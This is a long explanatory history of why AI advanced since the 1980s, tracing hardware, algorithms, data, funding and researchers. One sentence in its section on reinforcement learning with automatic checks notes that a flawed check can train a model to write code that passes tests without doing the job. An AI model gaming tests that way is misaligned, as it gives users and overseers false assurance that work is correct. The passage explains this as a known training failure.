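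Over the whole period since the 1980s, falling prices contributed far more to the growth in computing power than higher spending did. Colossus 2 is nearly 800 billion times as fast as a Cray-2, but its chips cost only about 370 times as much after inflation, so computing power per dollar has grown about two billion times. The advocates who pointed to better hardware in the 2000s were mostly extrapolating this fall in prices, which anyone with a fixed budget could benefit from. Since 2020, growth has depended much more on companies' willingness to spend.

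### Why neural networks gained more than rules

Parallel chips help only when a program has many operations that can run independently. A neural network has many such operations. Each unit in a layer computes its sum without needing the results of the others. Copies of the network can also process different training examples at the same time, and the program adds up the weight changes afterwards.

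Pomerleau and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the training of a neural network among the processors of Warp, a $350,000 machine at Carnegie Mellon with ten processors in a row. At first each processor simulated a tenth of the network's units, but fetching weights from its own memory slowed the arithmetic. In the improved version, nine processors each ran the entire network on ten different examples, while the remaining processor combined the weight changes. Each weight was passed down the row and used for ten examples at each processor, so the processors spent their time calculating instead of fetching. Warp trained NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, 340 times as fast as NETtalk's creators had on a computer about as fast as a DEC VAX-11/780.

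The method also scaled to much larger machines. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues ran many copies of a network side by side. They calculated that sharing weight changes between groups of copies would take under 1 per cent of the running time on a full machine, so speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors.

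Rule chaining has much less work that can be divided among processors, because the inference engine must apply one rule before it can determine which rules match next. Thousands of rules might be checked at once within a cycle, but Gupta, Forgy and colleagues (1986), in *Parallel Algorithms and Architectures for Rule-Based Systems*, found that this made programs less than ten times as fast. Each change to the working memory affected only a few rules, and some of those took far longer to check than others, which left processors idle. The engine also made only a few changes before the processors had to synchronize again.

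Gupta, Tambe and colleagues later beat that estimate with a working system. *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor* reports that one application ran 12.4 times as fast with 13 processes. Other researchers got larger gains by rewriting programs so that more rules could fire independently. Still, an ordinary expert system could use a dozen processors but had little work for thousands. It gained perhaps a thousandfold from higher clock speeds, but hardly at all from the parallelism that has supplied most of the growth since.

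### What speed alone would have fixed

Faster machines made ordinary expert systems cheaper to run and would have fixed the slowness of the "high-road" programs, but they would not have fixed the other faults of expert systems. MYCIN would still have double-counted evidence, XCON's rules would still have needed constant revision, and a program with a gap in its knowledge would still have reached the wrong answer.

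Faster computers also could not have replaced knowledge by letting programs try every possibility. With three options at each step, as in R1's task, each further step of exhaustive search triples the work, so a computer 500,000 times as fast can search only 12 steps further. Colossus 2 could search about 25 steps further than a Cray-2. R1 took about a thousand steps to complete a typical order, so no foreseeable hardware could have made its rules unnecessary.

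### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that the available hardware has often determined which ideas in AI succeed. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost at first and won later is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation, the standard method of computing how each weight should change, and most of the other components decades before the field took deep networks seriously.

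Hooker attributes much of the delay in getting neural networks to work well to ordinary processors, which carry out instructions largely in sequence and pass all their data through one narrow channel to memory. This design is poorly suited to matrix multiplication, which neural networks rely on. Symbolic AI suited both the processors and the favoured programming languages, Lisp and Prolog. Neural networks began to work well only after researchers in the 2000s started using graphics processing units (GPUs), parallel chips designed for drawing images. In 2012 Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with a small number of GPUs.

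Zhang and colleagues compared how fast 1980s computers ran neural networks. A Symbolics 3600 processed 35,000 connections a second, a VAX 8600 processed 2 million and a Connection Machine processed 180 million. The Connection Machine's figure excludes learning, and its speed fell to 40 million during full training. Even so, Lisp machines like the Symbolics, which AI researchers used, were among the worst computers available for experimenting with neural networks.

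The same measurements count against Hooker's inclusion of the Connection Machine among computers whose designers favoured logic programming and that suited neural networks poorly, since it was the fastest machine in the comparison. IBM's experimental GF11 was faster still. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) trained networks on it at 900 million connections a second while only 356 of its 566 processors were working. Suitable hardware therefore existed by 1989, but it was rare and expensive, and an H100 is nearly 200,000 times as fast as the GF11. Hooker's economic explanation holds up better. Specialized machines had too few buyers to pay for their development, whereas GPUs already had a mass market.

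Hooker concedes that the thesis is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware design, for instance by writing algorithms for chips that do not exist yet and so creating a market for them. Once neural networks were profitable, companies built chips to suit them, so the close fit between chips and neural networks today is partly a result of the networks' success.

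That fit may now hold back other ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry, that developers may keep to transformers, the 2017 network design behind most large language models, because transformers suit the chips, and neglect methods that could prove better. For someone designing a general AI on other principles, the relevant growth in computing since the 1980s may be closer to a thousandfold than to the 500,000-fold growth suggested by the H100.

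### What limits growth in 2026

Electricity is the most visible constraint on further growth. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes use, whereas a Cray-2 drew 180 kilowatts. Computers now do over 100 million times as many operations per unit of energy as the Cray-2 did, but developers have increased the number of operations even faster. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies must commit the money well before they know what the models trained there will be able to do.

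Growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, those runs' share of the world's AI computing power will have to double each year, unless the runs also last longer. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030. If they do, the share would have to rise about sixteenfold in four years, which looks hard to sustain alongside the demand from more than a billion users.

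Memory bandwidth limits how much of the chips' speed developers can use. The Cray-2 could fetch one number for every two operations, but an H100 can fetch only one 16-bit number for every 600. Its arithmetic circuits sit idle unless the program uses each number hundreds of times after fetching it. Training allows this because it applies the same weights to many examples, as it did on Warp. A language model answering a single user has to read its weights for each new word and does little arithmetic with each weight. Faster arithmetic therefore barely helps unless the operator processes many users' requests together.

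Cost may limit training compute before any of the physical limits do. If the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $100 million at the start would cost over $50 billion five years later. If budgets stopped growing and price-performance kept improving at its recent pace, training compute would rise by about half each year instead of fivefold, and a fivefold increase would take about four years.

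## Learning algorithms: what existed in 1989 and what was found later

Cheaper computing helps AI only if programs can use it to become more capable. By 1989 researchers had published four methods for this that still matter in 2026: backpropagation, convolutional networks, recurrent networks and temporal-difference learning. Most later discoveries fixed specific problems that made these methods fail as networks got bigger.

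### Backpropagation, one weight at a time

A network with units between its inputs and its outputs is hard to train because the examples don't specify what those "hidden" units should produce. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that backpropagation could solve this problem. The method calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the network's error. They were not the first to find it, and Hinton acknowledges in his lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, that it was invented several times in the 1970s and 1980s.

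A simple example network, with invented numbers, has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit receives 0.5. It applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and produces 0.622. The second weight is 0.8, so the output is 0.622 × 0.8 = 0.498. The correct output is 1. The error is half the square of the difference, ½ × 0.502² = 0.126.

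To find out how to change the first weight, the training program works backwards:

1. Raising the output slightly would cut the error by 0.502 times the rise.
2. Raising the hidden unit's value moves the output 0.8 times as much, which gives 0.502 × 0.8 = 0.402.
3. The slope of the logistic curve at this point is 0.622 × (1 − 0.622) = 0.235, so for the hidden unit's incoming total the figure is 0.402 × 0.235 = 0.094.
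4. The input is 1, so the figure for the weight itself is also 0.094.

The program multiplies this by a step size that the developer chooses. With a step size of 1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.594. On the next run the output is 0.515 and the error has fallen to 0.117.

Each step of the backward pass reuses the result of the one before, so a single pass calculates how changing each weight in the network would affect its error. Measuring these effects by changing one weight at a time would require running a billion-weight network a billion times for one update.

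Rumelhart and colleagues tried backpropagation on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The trees yield 104 facts that link two people by a relationship such as "aunt". After training on 100 of them, the network got the other four right. One hidden unit had come to represent a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the inputs contained neither. Four test cases are very few, but the network had learned concepts that the builder of an expert system would have had to supply by hand.

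### The other methods of the 1980s

A convolutional network uses the same small set of weights all over an image. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes one built to read postal codes. In its first layer, each unit took input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and 576 units covering different patches shared the same 26 weights, so once the network had learned to detect a stroke in one corner, it could detect that stroke anywhere. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights to learn, so fewer than 10,000 training digits were enough. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 3.4 per cent of the test digits.

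Le Cun and colleagues reduced the hand-built knowledge to a general fact about images, that a feature useful in one place is probably useful in others. Their network learned the shapes of the digits through training.

Recurrent networks handle sequences. At each step, the network receives the next item and its own hidden state from the step before, which serves as a memory. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a network designed by Jeffrey Elman to predict the next symbol in strings from a small artificial grammar, and found that it could learn the grammar perfectly. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained such a network to predict the next word in 10,000 computer-generated sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. It learned roughly how often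 each possible word came next. Large language models train on the same task with real text and a far larger vocabulary.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes how a program can correct its predictions before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance on Monday that it will rain on Saturday, and 75 per cent on Tuesday. An ordinary learning program waits until Saturday to correct both forecasts. A temporal-difference program corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday by moving it part of the way towards 75 per cent. If it moves the forecast a tenth of the way, the forecast for a similar Monday becomes 52.5 per cent. The same procedure can estimate a player's chance of winning from each position in a game, and Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 used a version of it. Sutton supplied the general theory and proved that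 the method converges on correct predictions in some special cases.

### Why these methods were marginal

Most AI researchers of the 1980s paid little attention to neural networks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that a network with a single layer of weights could recognize only a limited range of patterns. According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. Adding hidden layers overcame the limitation, and backpropagation could train them, but it was mostly researchers in psychology and engineering departments who continued this work.

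By the 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation because it seemed unable to make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks and a few others. Hinton argues in his slides that everyone misunderstood why. He says that labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the initial weights badly, and they used the wrong function in each unit. Only the last two are faults in the algorithm, and both turned out to have simple fixes.

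### From rules to probability, then to networks

AI first moved away from hand-written rules by turning to probability. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, set out in his 1988 book, represent causes and effects as linked probabilities and update all of them as evidence arrives. In an example from Hinton's slides, a house shakes, and the only likely causes are an earthquake and a truck hitting it, each with a probability of about one half. News of an earthquake cuts the probability of a truck to 1 in 5,000, because the earthquake already explains the shaking. MYCIN's certainty factors could not make this adjustment, because a rule that concluded "truck" from the shaking would support that conclusion just as strongly whatever other rules had found.

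Pearl's method gave expert systems a sound way to handle uncertainty, which they had handled poorly. It did much less to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because Pearl expected human experts to define the relationships in the network.

IBM's speech group had started to get around the bottleneck in the 1970s. Fred Jelinek's team counted how often one word followed another in a large body of text and used the resulting probabilities, rather than hand-written grammar rules, to guess which word a speaker had intended. Machine-readable text was scarce, and the team's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust suit. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. According to Communications of the ACM, statistical methods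 had displaced hand-written rules in language processing by about 1992. A probabilistic approach also shaped the standard AI textbook of 1995.

Neural networks took longer to return to favour. In 1996 NCR built a digit reader from Bell Labs, where LeCun worked, into its cheque-processing machines, but neural networks remained a minority interest until about 2010. The revival began with speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton and two students took only months to match a system that Microsoft had been developing for over a decade. Then in 2012 a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses at the object in a photograph. It failed on 16.4 per cent of the images, compared with 26.1 per cent for the best rival. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe it as basically the kind of network that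 LeCun had been developing for years, with a few novelties, trained on over a million labelled images with very efficient use of GPUs.

### Signals that fade

Networks with many layers are hard to train because of step 3 in the example above. Each time the backward pass goes through a logistic unit, it multiplies the signal by the slope of the logistic curve, which never exceeds 0.25. With weights of 1, the signal shrinks to less than a millionth of its original size after ten units, so the early layers hardly learn.

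The vanishing-gradient problem is worst in recurrent networks, because running one for 100 steps is equivalent to running a network of 100 layers. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) reviewed Hochreiter's 1991 analysis of the problem. Larger weights don't solve it, because they can make the signal explode instead and tend to push the units onto the flat ends of the activation curve, where the slope is close to zero.

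Their remedy, the LSTM unit, contains a memory cell whose content is multiplied by exactly 1 when it passes to the next step. New information adds to the content instead of replacing it. The error signal is also multiplied by 1 at each step on the way back, so it stays the same size even after 1,000 steps. Two gates, which the network learns to operate, control what enters the cell and when its content affects other units. On artificial tasks, LSTM networks learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

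He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used a similar shortcut between layers. A block of ordinary layers computes a function F(*x*) of its input *x*, and a residual block then adds the input to the result, producing F(*x*) + *x*. They compared networks with and without these shortcuts on ImageNet, this time counting only the first guess. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the ordinary network's error from 27.9 to 28.5 per cent, but cut the residual network's error from 27.9 to 25.0 per cent.

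Kaiming He and colleagues found that a deeper ordinary network did worse than a shallower one even on its training images, although it could in principle have copied the shallower one and passed the data unchanged through the extra layers. They suspected that it is hard to train ordinary layers to leave their input unchanged. A residual block does so by default when its weights are close to zero. The added *x* also gives the signal a direct path back through the network, but they thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they had measured the signals in the ordinary network and found that they did not vanish. Using residual blocks, they trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet.

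### Unstable training

Perhaps the simplest improvement was replacing the logistic function with the rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, *x*), where *x* is the unit's total input. Its slope is 1 for every positive total, so the backward pass doesn't shrink the signal there. Bengio and colleagues call it a surprise that this made deep networks easy to train. Before then, researchers had avoided the difficulty of training them by "pre-training" a network one layer at a time to reconstruct its input, and using backpropagation only for the final adjustments.

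Initial weights matter for a similar reason. Training starts from random weights. If each unit sums 100 inputs, and the first layer's inputs and all the weights have a typical size of 1, the first layer's totals are typically about 10. In the next layer they are about 100, and after ten layers about 10 billion. Weights of typical size 0.1 keep the totals near 1. Normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network as it runs, keep them in a similar range throughout training. According to He and colleagues, these two measures largely solved the problem of vanishing and exploding signals.

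An optimiser sets how much each weight changes at each training step. The 1986 paper already used momentum, which adds part of the previous change to the current one, so steps in a consistent direction build up. Adam, a popular optimiser from 2014, also gives each weight its own step size, with smaller steps for weights whose error signals are large. Gains of this kind are modest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed such improvements one at a time from a small transformer and found that most saved less than half of the compute (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

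The mathematics for all of these fixes was available in 1989, and a programmer could have put max(0, *x*) into a network with one line of code. But researchers had no way to find out that it mattered until they could train deep networks on large sets of examples and compare the results, which takes a lot of computing. This supports the optimists' view that better hardware makes the design problem easier, at least for designs that improve by trial and error.

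### Attention and the transformer

LSTM networks still had two weaknesses. They read a text one word at a time, so a parallel chip could not work on the thousandth word until it had finished the 999 before it. They also had to compress everything they had read into a hidden state of fixed size. In the 2014 translation networks, one such state had to represent a whole sentence.

Attention gives each word a direct link to every other word. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word by multiplying the word's current representation by three sets of learned weights. The query represents what the word needs from others, the key represents what it can be matched on, and the value is the information it passes along. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three tables, Q, K and V, the formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer,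 is:

softmax(QK^T / √d) V

Here *d* is the length of each query and key. QK^T compares every query with every key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers.

In an example with invented numbers and *d* = 4, the query for "herself" in the sentence "Mary hurt herself" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

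| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| hurt | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| herself | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |

The new representation of "herself" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (0, 0) = (0.67, 0.09). Most of it comes from "Mary", so later layers can treat "herself" as referring to Mary. During training, backpropagation adjusts the weights that produce the queries and keys until useful pairs of words match, so nobody has to write a rule about reflexive pronouns.

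Without the division by √4, "Mary" would get a weight of 0.87 and "hurt" less than 0.02. Longer queries and keys spread the raw scores out further, and dividing by √*d* counteracts this. Otherwise, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one word, and the slopes that training relies on would become tiny.

A transformer is a stack of many attention layers alternating with ordinary layers, joined by residual connections. Each attention layer has several sets of queries, keys and values. Attention does not depend on word order, so the network needs separate information about each word's position. Attention links any two words in one step, however far apart they are, and the computation for all the words in a training text is a matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs. However, the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, from nine for three words to a million for a thousand.

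Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over LSTM networks grows with training compute. The smallest training runs they compared used about 10^16 FLOP, which would have taken a Cray-2 about eight years at the speed it reached on neural networks. Even if researchers in the 1980s had thought of the transformer, they could hardly have discovered how good it was.

### Learning by predicting text

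Developers first train a language model on ordinary text, a stage now called pretraining. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that follows. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely in that context.

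The correct answer to each prediction is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Sutton pointed out in 1988 that a program that learns to predict can likewise take its examples from ordinary experience, without a teacher. A transformer also learns from every position in a text at once. A mask hides the later tokens from each position, and one pass over 1,000 tokens yields nearly 1,000 predictions to correct.

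To make a pretrained model follow instructions, developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a reward for success, without being given the correct answer. To train language models this way, developers use problems on which another program can check the result. The checking program compares the final number in a mathematics problem with the known answer, runs tests on code or verifies a formal proof.

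Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and two pass the check. Those two get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. One common method then makes every token of the two successful solutions more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token of the six failures less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Over many problems, approaches that tend to succeed become more frequent. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

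This is why pretraining has to come first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model choosing at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts. Reinforcement learning of this kind would have been hopeless on any machine in 1989, because no model existed that sometimes got the answer right.

In a prominent example published in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. As training went on, the model's solutions grew longer and included more checking of earlier steps. Developers have since extended the method to proofs in formal languages and to long software tasks, in which the model edits a program and runs its tests many times before it receives a reward. The method works less well for tasks such as writing a good essay or giving sound business advice, because no program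 can reliably check the result. A flawed check can also train the model to do the wrong thing, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job.

### Scaling laws

Developers can predict fairly well how much pretraining will reduce a model's error. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a widely used formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average error per token on text it has not seen.
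- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and *a* determine how much error comes from the model being too small, and how fast that part falls as N grows.
- B and *b* do the same for the shortage of data.

Researchers find E, A, B, *a* and *b* by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues found values close to E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 400, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. With these values, a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens has an error of 1.7 + 0.35 + 0.52 = 2.57, equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens. Using ten times the weights and ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and halves the part of the error that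 training can remove. The total error is then 1.7 + 0.16 + 0.27 = 2.13, or about 8 equally likely tokens.

The formula also shows that the best way to use additional compute is to increase weights and data at about the same rate. If only the model grows tenfold, the error falls only to 2.38, because limited data still adds 0.52. An earlier scaling law had led Kaplan and colleagues (2020) to recommend putting more of the compute into larger models. Gundlach and colleagues report that later research traced this mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had measured. Scaling laws are curves fitted to measurements, so they can be misleading when extended far beyond the measured range.

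The scaling law also does not predict abilities. An error of 2.13 is an average over all kinds of text, and it does not show whether a model can do long division or find a fault in a contract. The constants hold only for one type of network and one mixture of data, so the law could not have predicted the transformer. It assumes a supply of fresh text and leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. An optimist can use the law to argue that more compute will keep reducing the prediction error, but needs other evidence that this leads to AGI.

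### Around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

John McDermott's team had to get R1's knowledge from experts one mistake at a time and write each piece as a rule. A language model learns from what experts have already written for people. Suppose a medical textbook explains that doctors avoid a certain drug in meningitis because too little of it reaches the brain. Training the model to predict the words after "because" shifts its weights toward associating the drug with that reason. MYCIN's rule about antibiotics and meningitis did not include the reason for it.

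Learning from text also avoids Cyc's problem with conflicting rules. A model that predicts text can learn from sources that disagree, because it learns what tends to follow in each context. For example, dead people stay dead in a medical report but may come back to life in a ghost story, and the preceding words are usually enough to distinguish the two.

A neural network stores what it learns in a form that people cannot easily read. XCON's engineers could at least find the rule behind a wrong configuration, but a neural network's weights have "no documented correspondence to specific pieces of knowledge", according to Communications of the ACM. Pearl dismisses such methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

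Text also leaves out what experts never wrote down, which included much of the knowledge behind R1. Reinforcement learning can recover some of it by letting a model make mistakes and having a program catch them. This would suit a task like R1's well, since a program can check whether a computer order is complete and its parts fit together, but someone who knows the field still has to write that program.

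## Data, money and research labour

Goertzel's list of advances omits data, money and the number of people working on AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues added data and money in 2010. All three have grown enormously since the 1980s. Data is the most likely of the three to have mattered as much as faster computers, because a network that learns from text can't be trained without it.

### From a million words to trillions

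The best-known collection of English text for computer research in the 1980s was the Brown Corpus, which two linguists at Brown University had assembled in the 1960s. It holds 1,014,312 words of American prose published in 1961. A British counterpart of the same size followed in the 1970s. IBM's collection of legal documents was exceptionally large, at 100 million words. British researchers did not finish a general collection of that size until 1994.

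Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the million-word Brown Corpus comes to about 1.35 million tokens, and Qwen3's training set is about 27 million times as large. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish the Brown Corpus in under nine days and Qwen3's training set in about 600,000 years. These figures slightly overstate the newer set's advantage, because the Brown linguists chose their 500 samples to cover a range of genres, whereas text from the web is repetitive and full of errors.

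Unlimited computing power would not have made up for the shortage of text. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, an infinitely large model trained on IBM's 100 million words would have an error equivalent to choosing among about 46 equally likely tokens, compared with 8 for a modest model trained on 200 billion tokens. The formula may be inaccurate for so little text, but the gap is wide.

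No one could have bought the text either. The US Office of Education paid about $23,000 for the Brown Corpus in 1963–64. At that price per word, a training set the size of Qwen3's would cost about $600 billion, or over $6 trillion in today's money. Developers got their text far more cheaply because people had put most of it on the web for other reasons.

### Simple methods with a lot of text

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), three researchers at Google, drew on the growth of text collections to argue that researchers in language processing should stop looking for elegant theories and rely on data. Physicists can hope for short equations, they argued, but even an incomplete grammar of English takes over 1,700 pages. They claimed that simple methods with a great deal of data beat elaborate methods with little.

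A simple method in this sense could be a table of counts. In 2006 Google released one that listed how often sequences of up to five words occurred in a trillion words of web text. To guess the word after "the cat sat on", a program looks up which word most often followed those four. If it finds nothing, it looks up "cat sat on" instead.

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill tested the effect of more text on a narrow problem, choosing between easily confused words such as "principal" and "principle". They trained several learning programs on up to a billion words. All of them were still improving at a billion words, and the weakest program trained on that much text did better than the strongest trained on a million words.

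Later results support the 2009 advice to learn from ordinary text instead of writing theories by hand as Lenat did with Cyc. They don't support the claim that a simple method with more data beats an elaborate one with less. In 2007 Google was building language models from two trillion tokens, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 34*, a history of these collections. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth as many. GPT-3 could still write coherent pages and answer unfamiliar questions, which no table of five-word sequences can do. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10^23 such sequences, so a table will lack entries for much of any new text.

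### When human text runs short

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the size of the web, discounted low-quality pages and allowed for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to exhaust this stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. A training set nine times the size of Qwen3's would exceed their central figure. The estimate excludes private messages and anything models might learn from video.

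Developers partly get round the limit with synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code for Qwen3, so not all of the 36 trillion tokens came from people. A model trained on such data may learn another model's mistakes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on the output of the one before. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and after several generations the output was badly degraded. However, they did not filter the output. Developers can add information that the model did not have by running the code it writes and discarding whatever fails.

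Reinforcement learning takes this further. A thousand problems with eight attempts each yield eight thousand marked examples, and the improved model can then try harder problems. The developer needs problems with reliable checks, but no new human text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a model's error at predicting text does not depend on this second stage of training, even though this stage teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Running out of text would therefore slow one kind of training without necessarily stopping progress.

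So far there is little sign of a slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found no shortage of data or computing power holding the company back, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

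### A hundred billion dollars a year

Senator gives the typical estimate of AI investment in 1985 as about $1 billion, and cites the Stanford AI Index's figure of more than $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, the 1985 figure is about $3 billion, so investment grew roughly 85-fold.

The two figures count different things. The AI Index includes mergers and acquisitions, and when one company buys another, the money goes to the acquired company's shareholders and may not fund any new research. Senator gives no breakdown for 1985. Both figures cover only commercial investment, so they omit government programmes such as Strategic Computing, which mattered more in the 1980s than their equivalents do now.

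Spending is much higher still in 2026. The chips in the Colossus 2 data centre alone would cost roughly $17 billion, more than five times what the whole industry invested in 1985. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Revenue, like investment, pays for more computing. Much of this money should not count as a separate advance, since it has mainly bought more hardware.

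Most of the AGI specialists surveyed in 2009 did not expect $100 billion a year in research funding to help much. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference held in Washington that March. It asked when AI would pass for human in conversation, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science, and surpass people altogether. It also asked how that funding, if devoted to AGI, would change the timing.

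Most respondents thought the money would make no great difference. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several thought the money would slow progress, because researchers would turn to fundraising and administration. Several mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning and favoured modest grants for groups with different approaches. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the published version of the survey, reports that respondents were especially doubtful about funding concentrated on a few approaches. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the money. However, the survey had only 21 respondents, all from one conference, and six of them were doctoral students.

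Something close to the experiment has since taken place, and the respondents look badly wrong about concentrated funding. A hundred billion dollars in 2009 equals about $146 billion in 2024, well below the AI Index total for that year. Companies put much of the money into a single approach, large language models, and the resulting systems can hold human-like conversations, do schoolwork and solve famous open problems in mathematics.

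They have a better case on breakthroughs. Eight people wrote the transformer paper in 2017, when spending was far below its present level, and investors funded larger systems after small groups had shown them methods worth scaling up. The survey question was also about research on AGI, whereas companies have spent heavily on products and data centres. Someone who thinks, as Voss and Jovanović do, that language models are the wrong route to AGI could still argue that most of the money has not gone towards it.

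### More researchers

Research effort is harder to measure than money. As a rough guide, Senator counted paper titles at the main American AI conference. In 1982, nine titles contained "expert" or "expert system". In 2025, 264 mentioned large language models, up from one in 2022. Titles are an incomplete measure, because only four of the 23 papers about applications at the 1982 conference had "expert" in the title. Counting the other 19 raises the 1982 total to 28 and cuts the growth from 29-fold to about ninefold. The counts also cover only one conference and leave out companies' unpublished research.

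More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research behaves the same way, a ninefold or even 29-fold increase may have done little more than keep progress steady.

### AI as a researcher

AI now does some of the research labour. Lenat tried something like this before Cyc with EURISKO, a program that looked for new rules of thumb and could revise its own, but it depended heavily on his guidance. No designer in the 1980s had a program that could take over a substantial part of the research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history.

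In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, its AI model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers only one company and measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ a lot from its share of the progress. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the work, its contribution to better models could be much smaller than 26 per cent.

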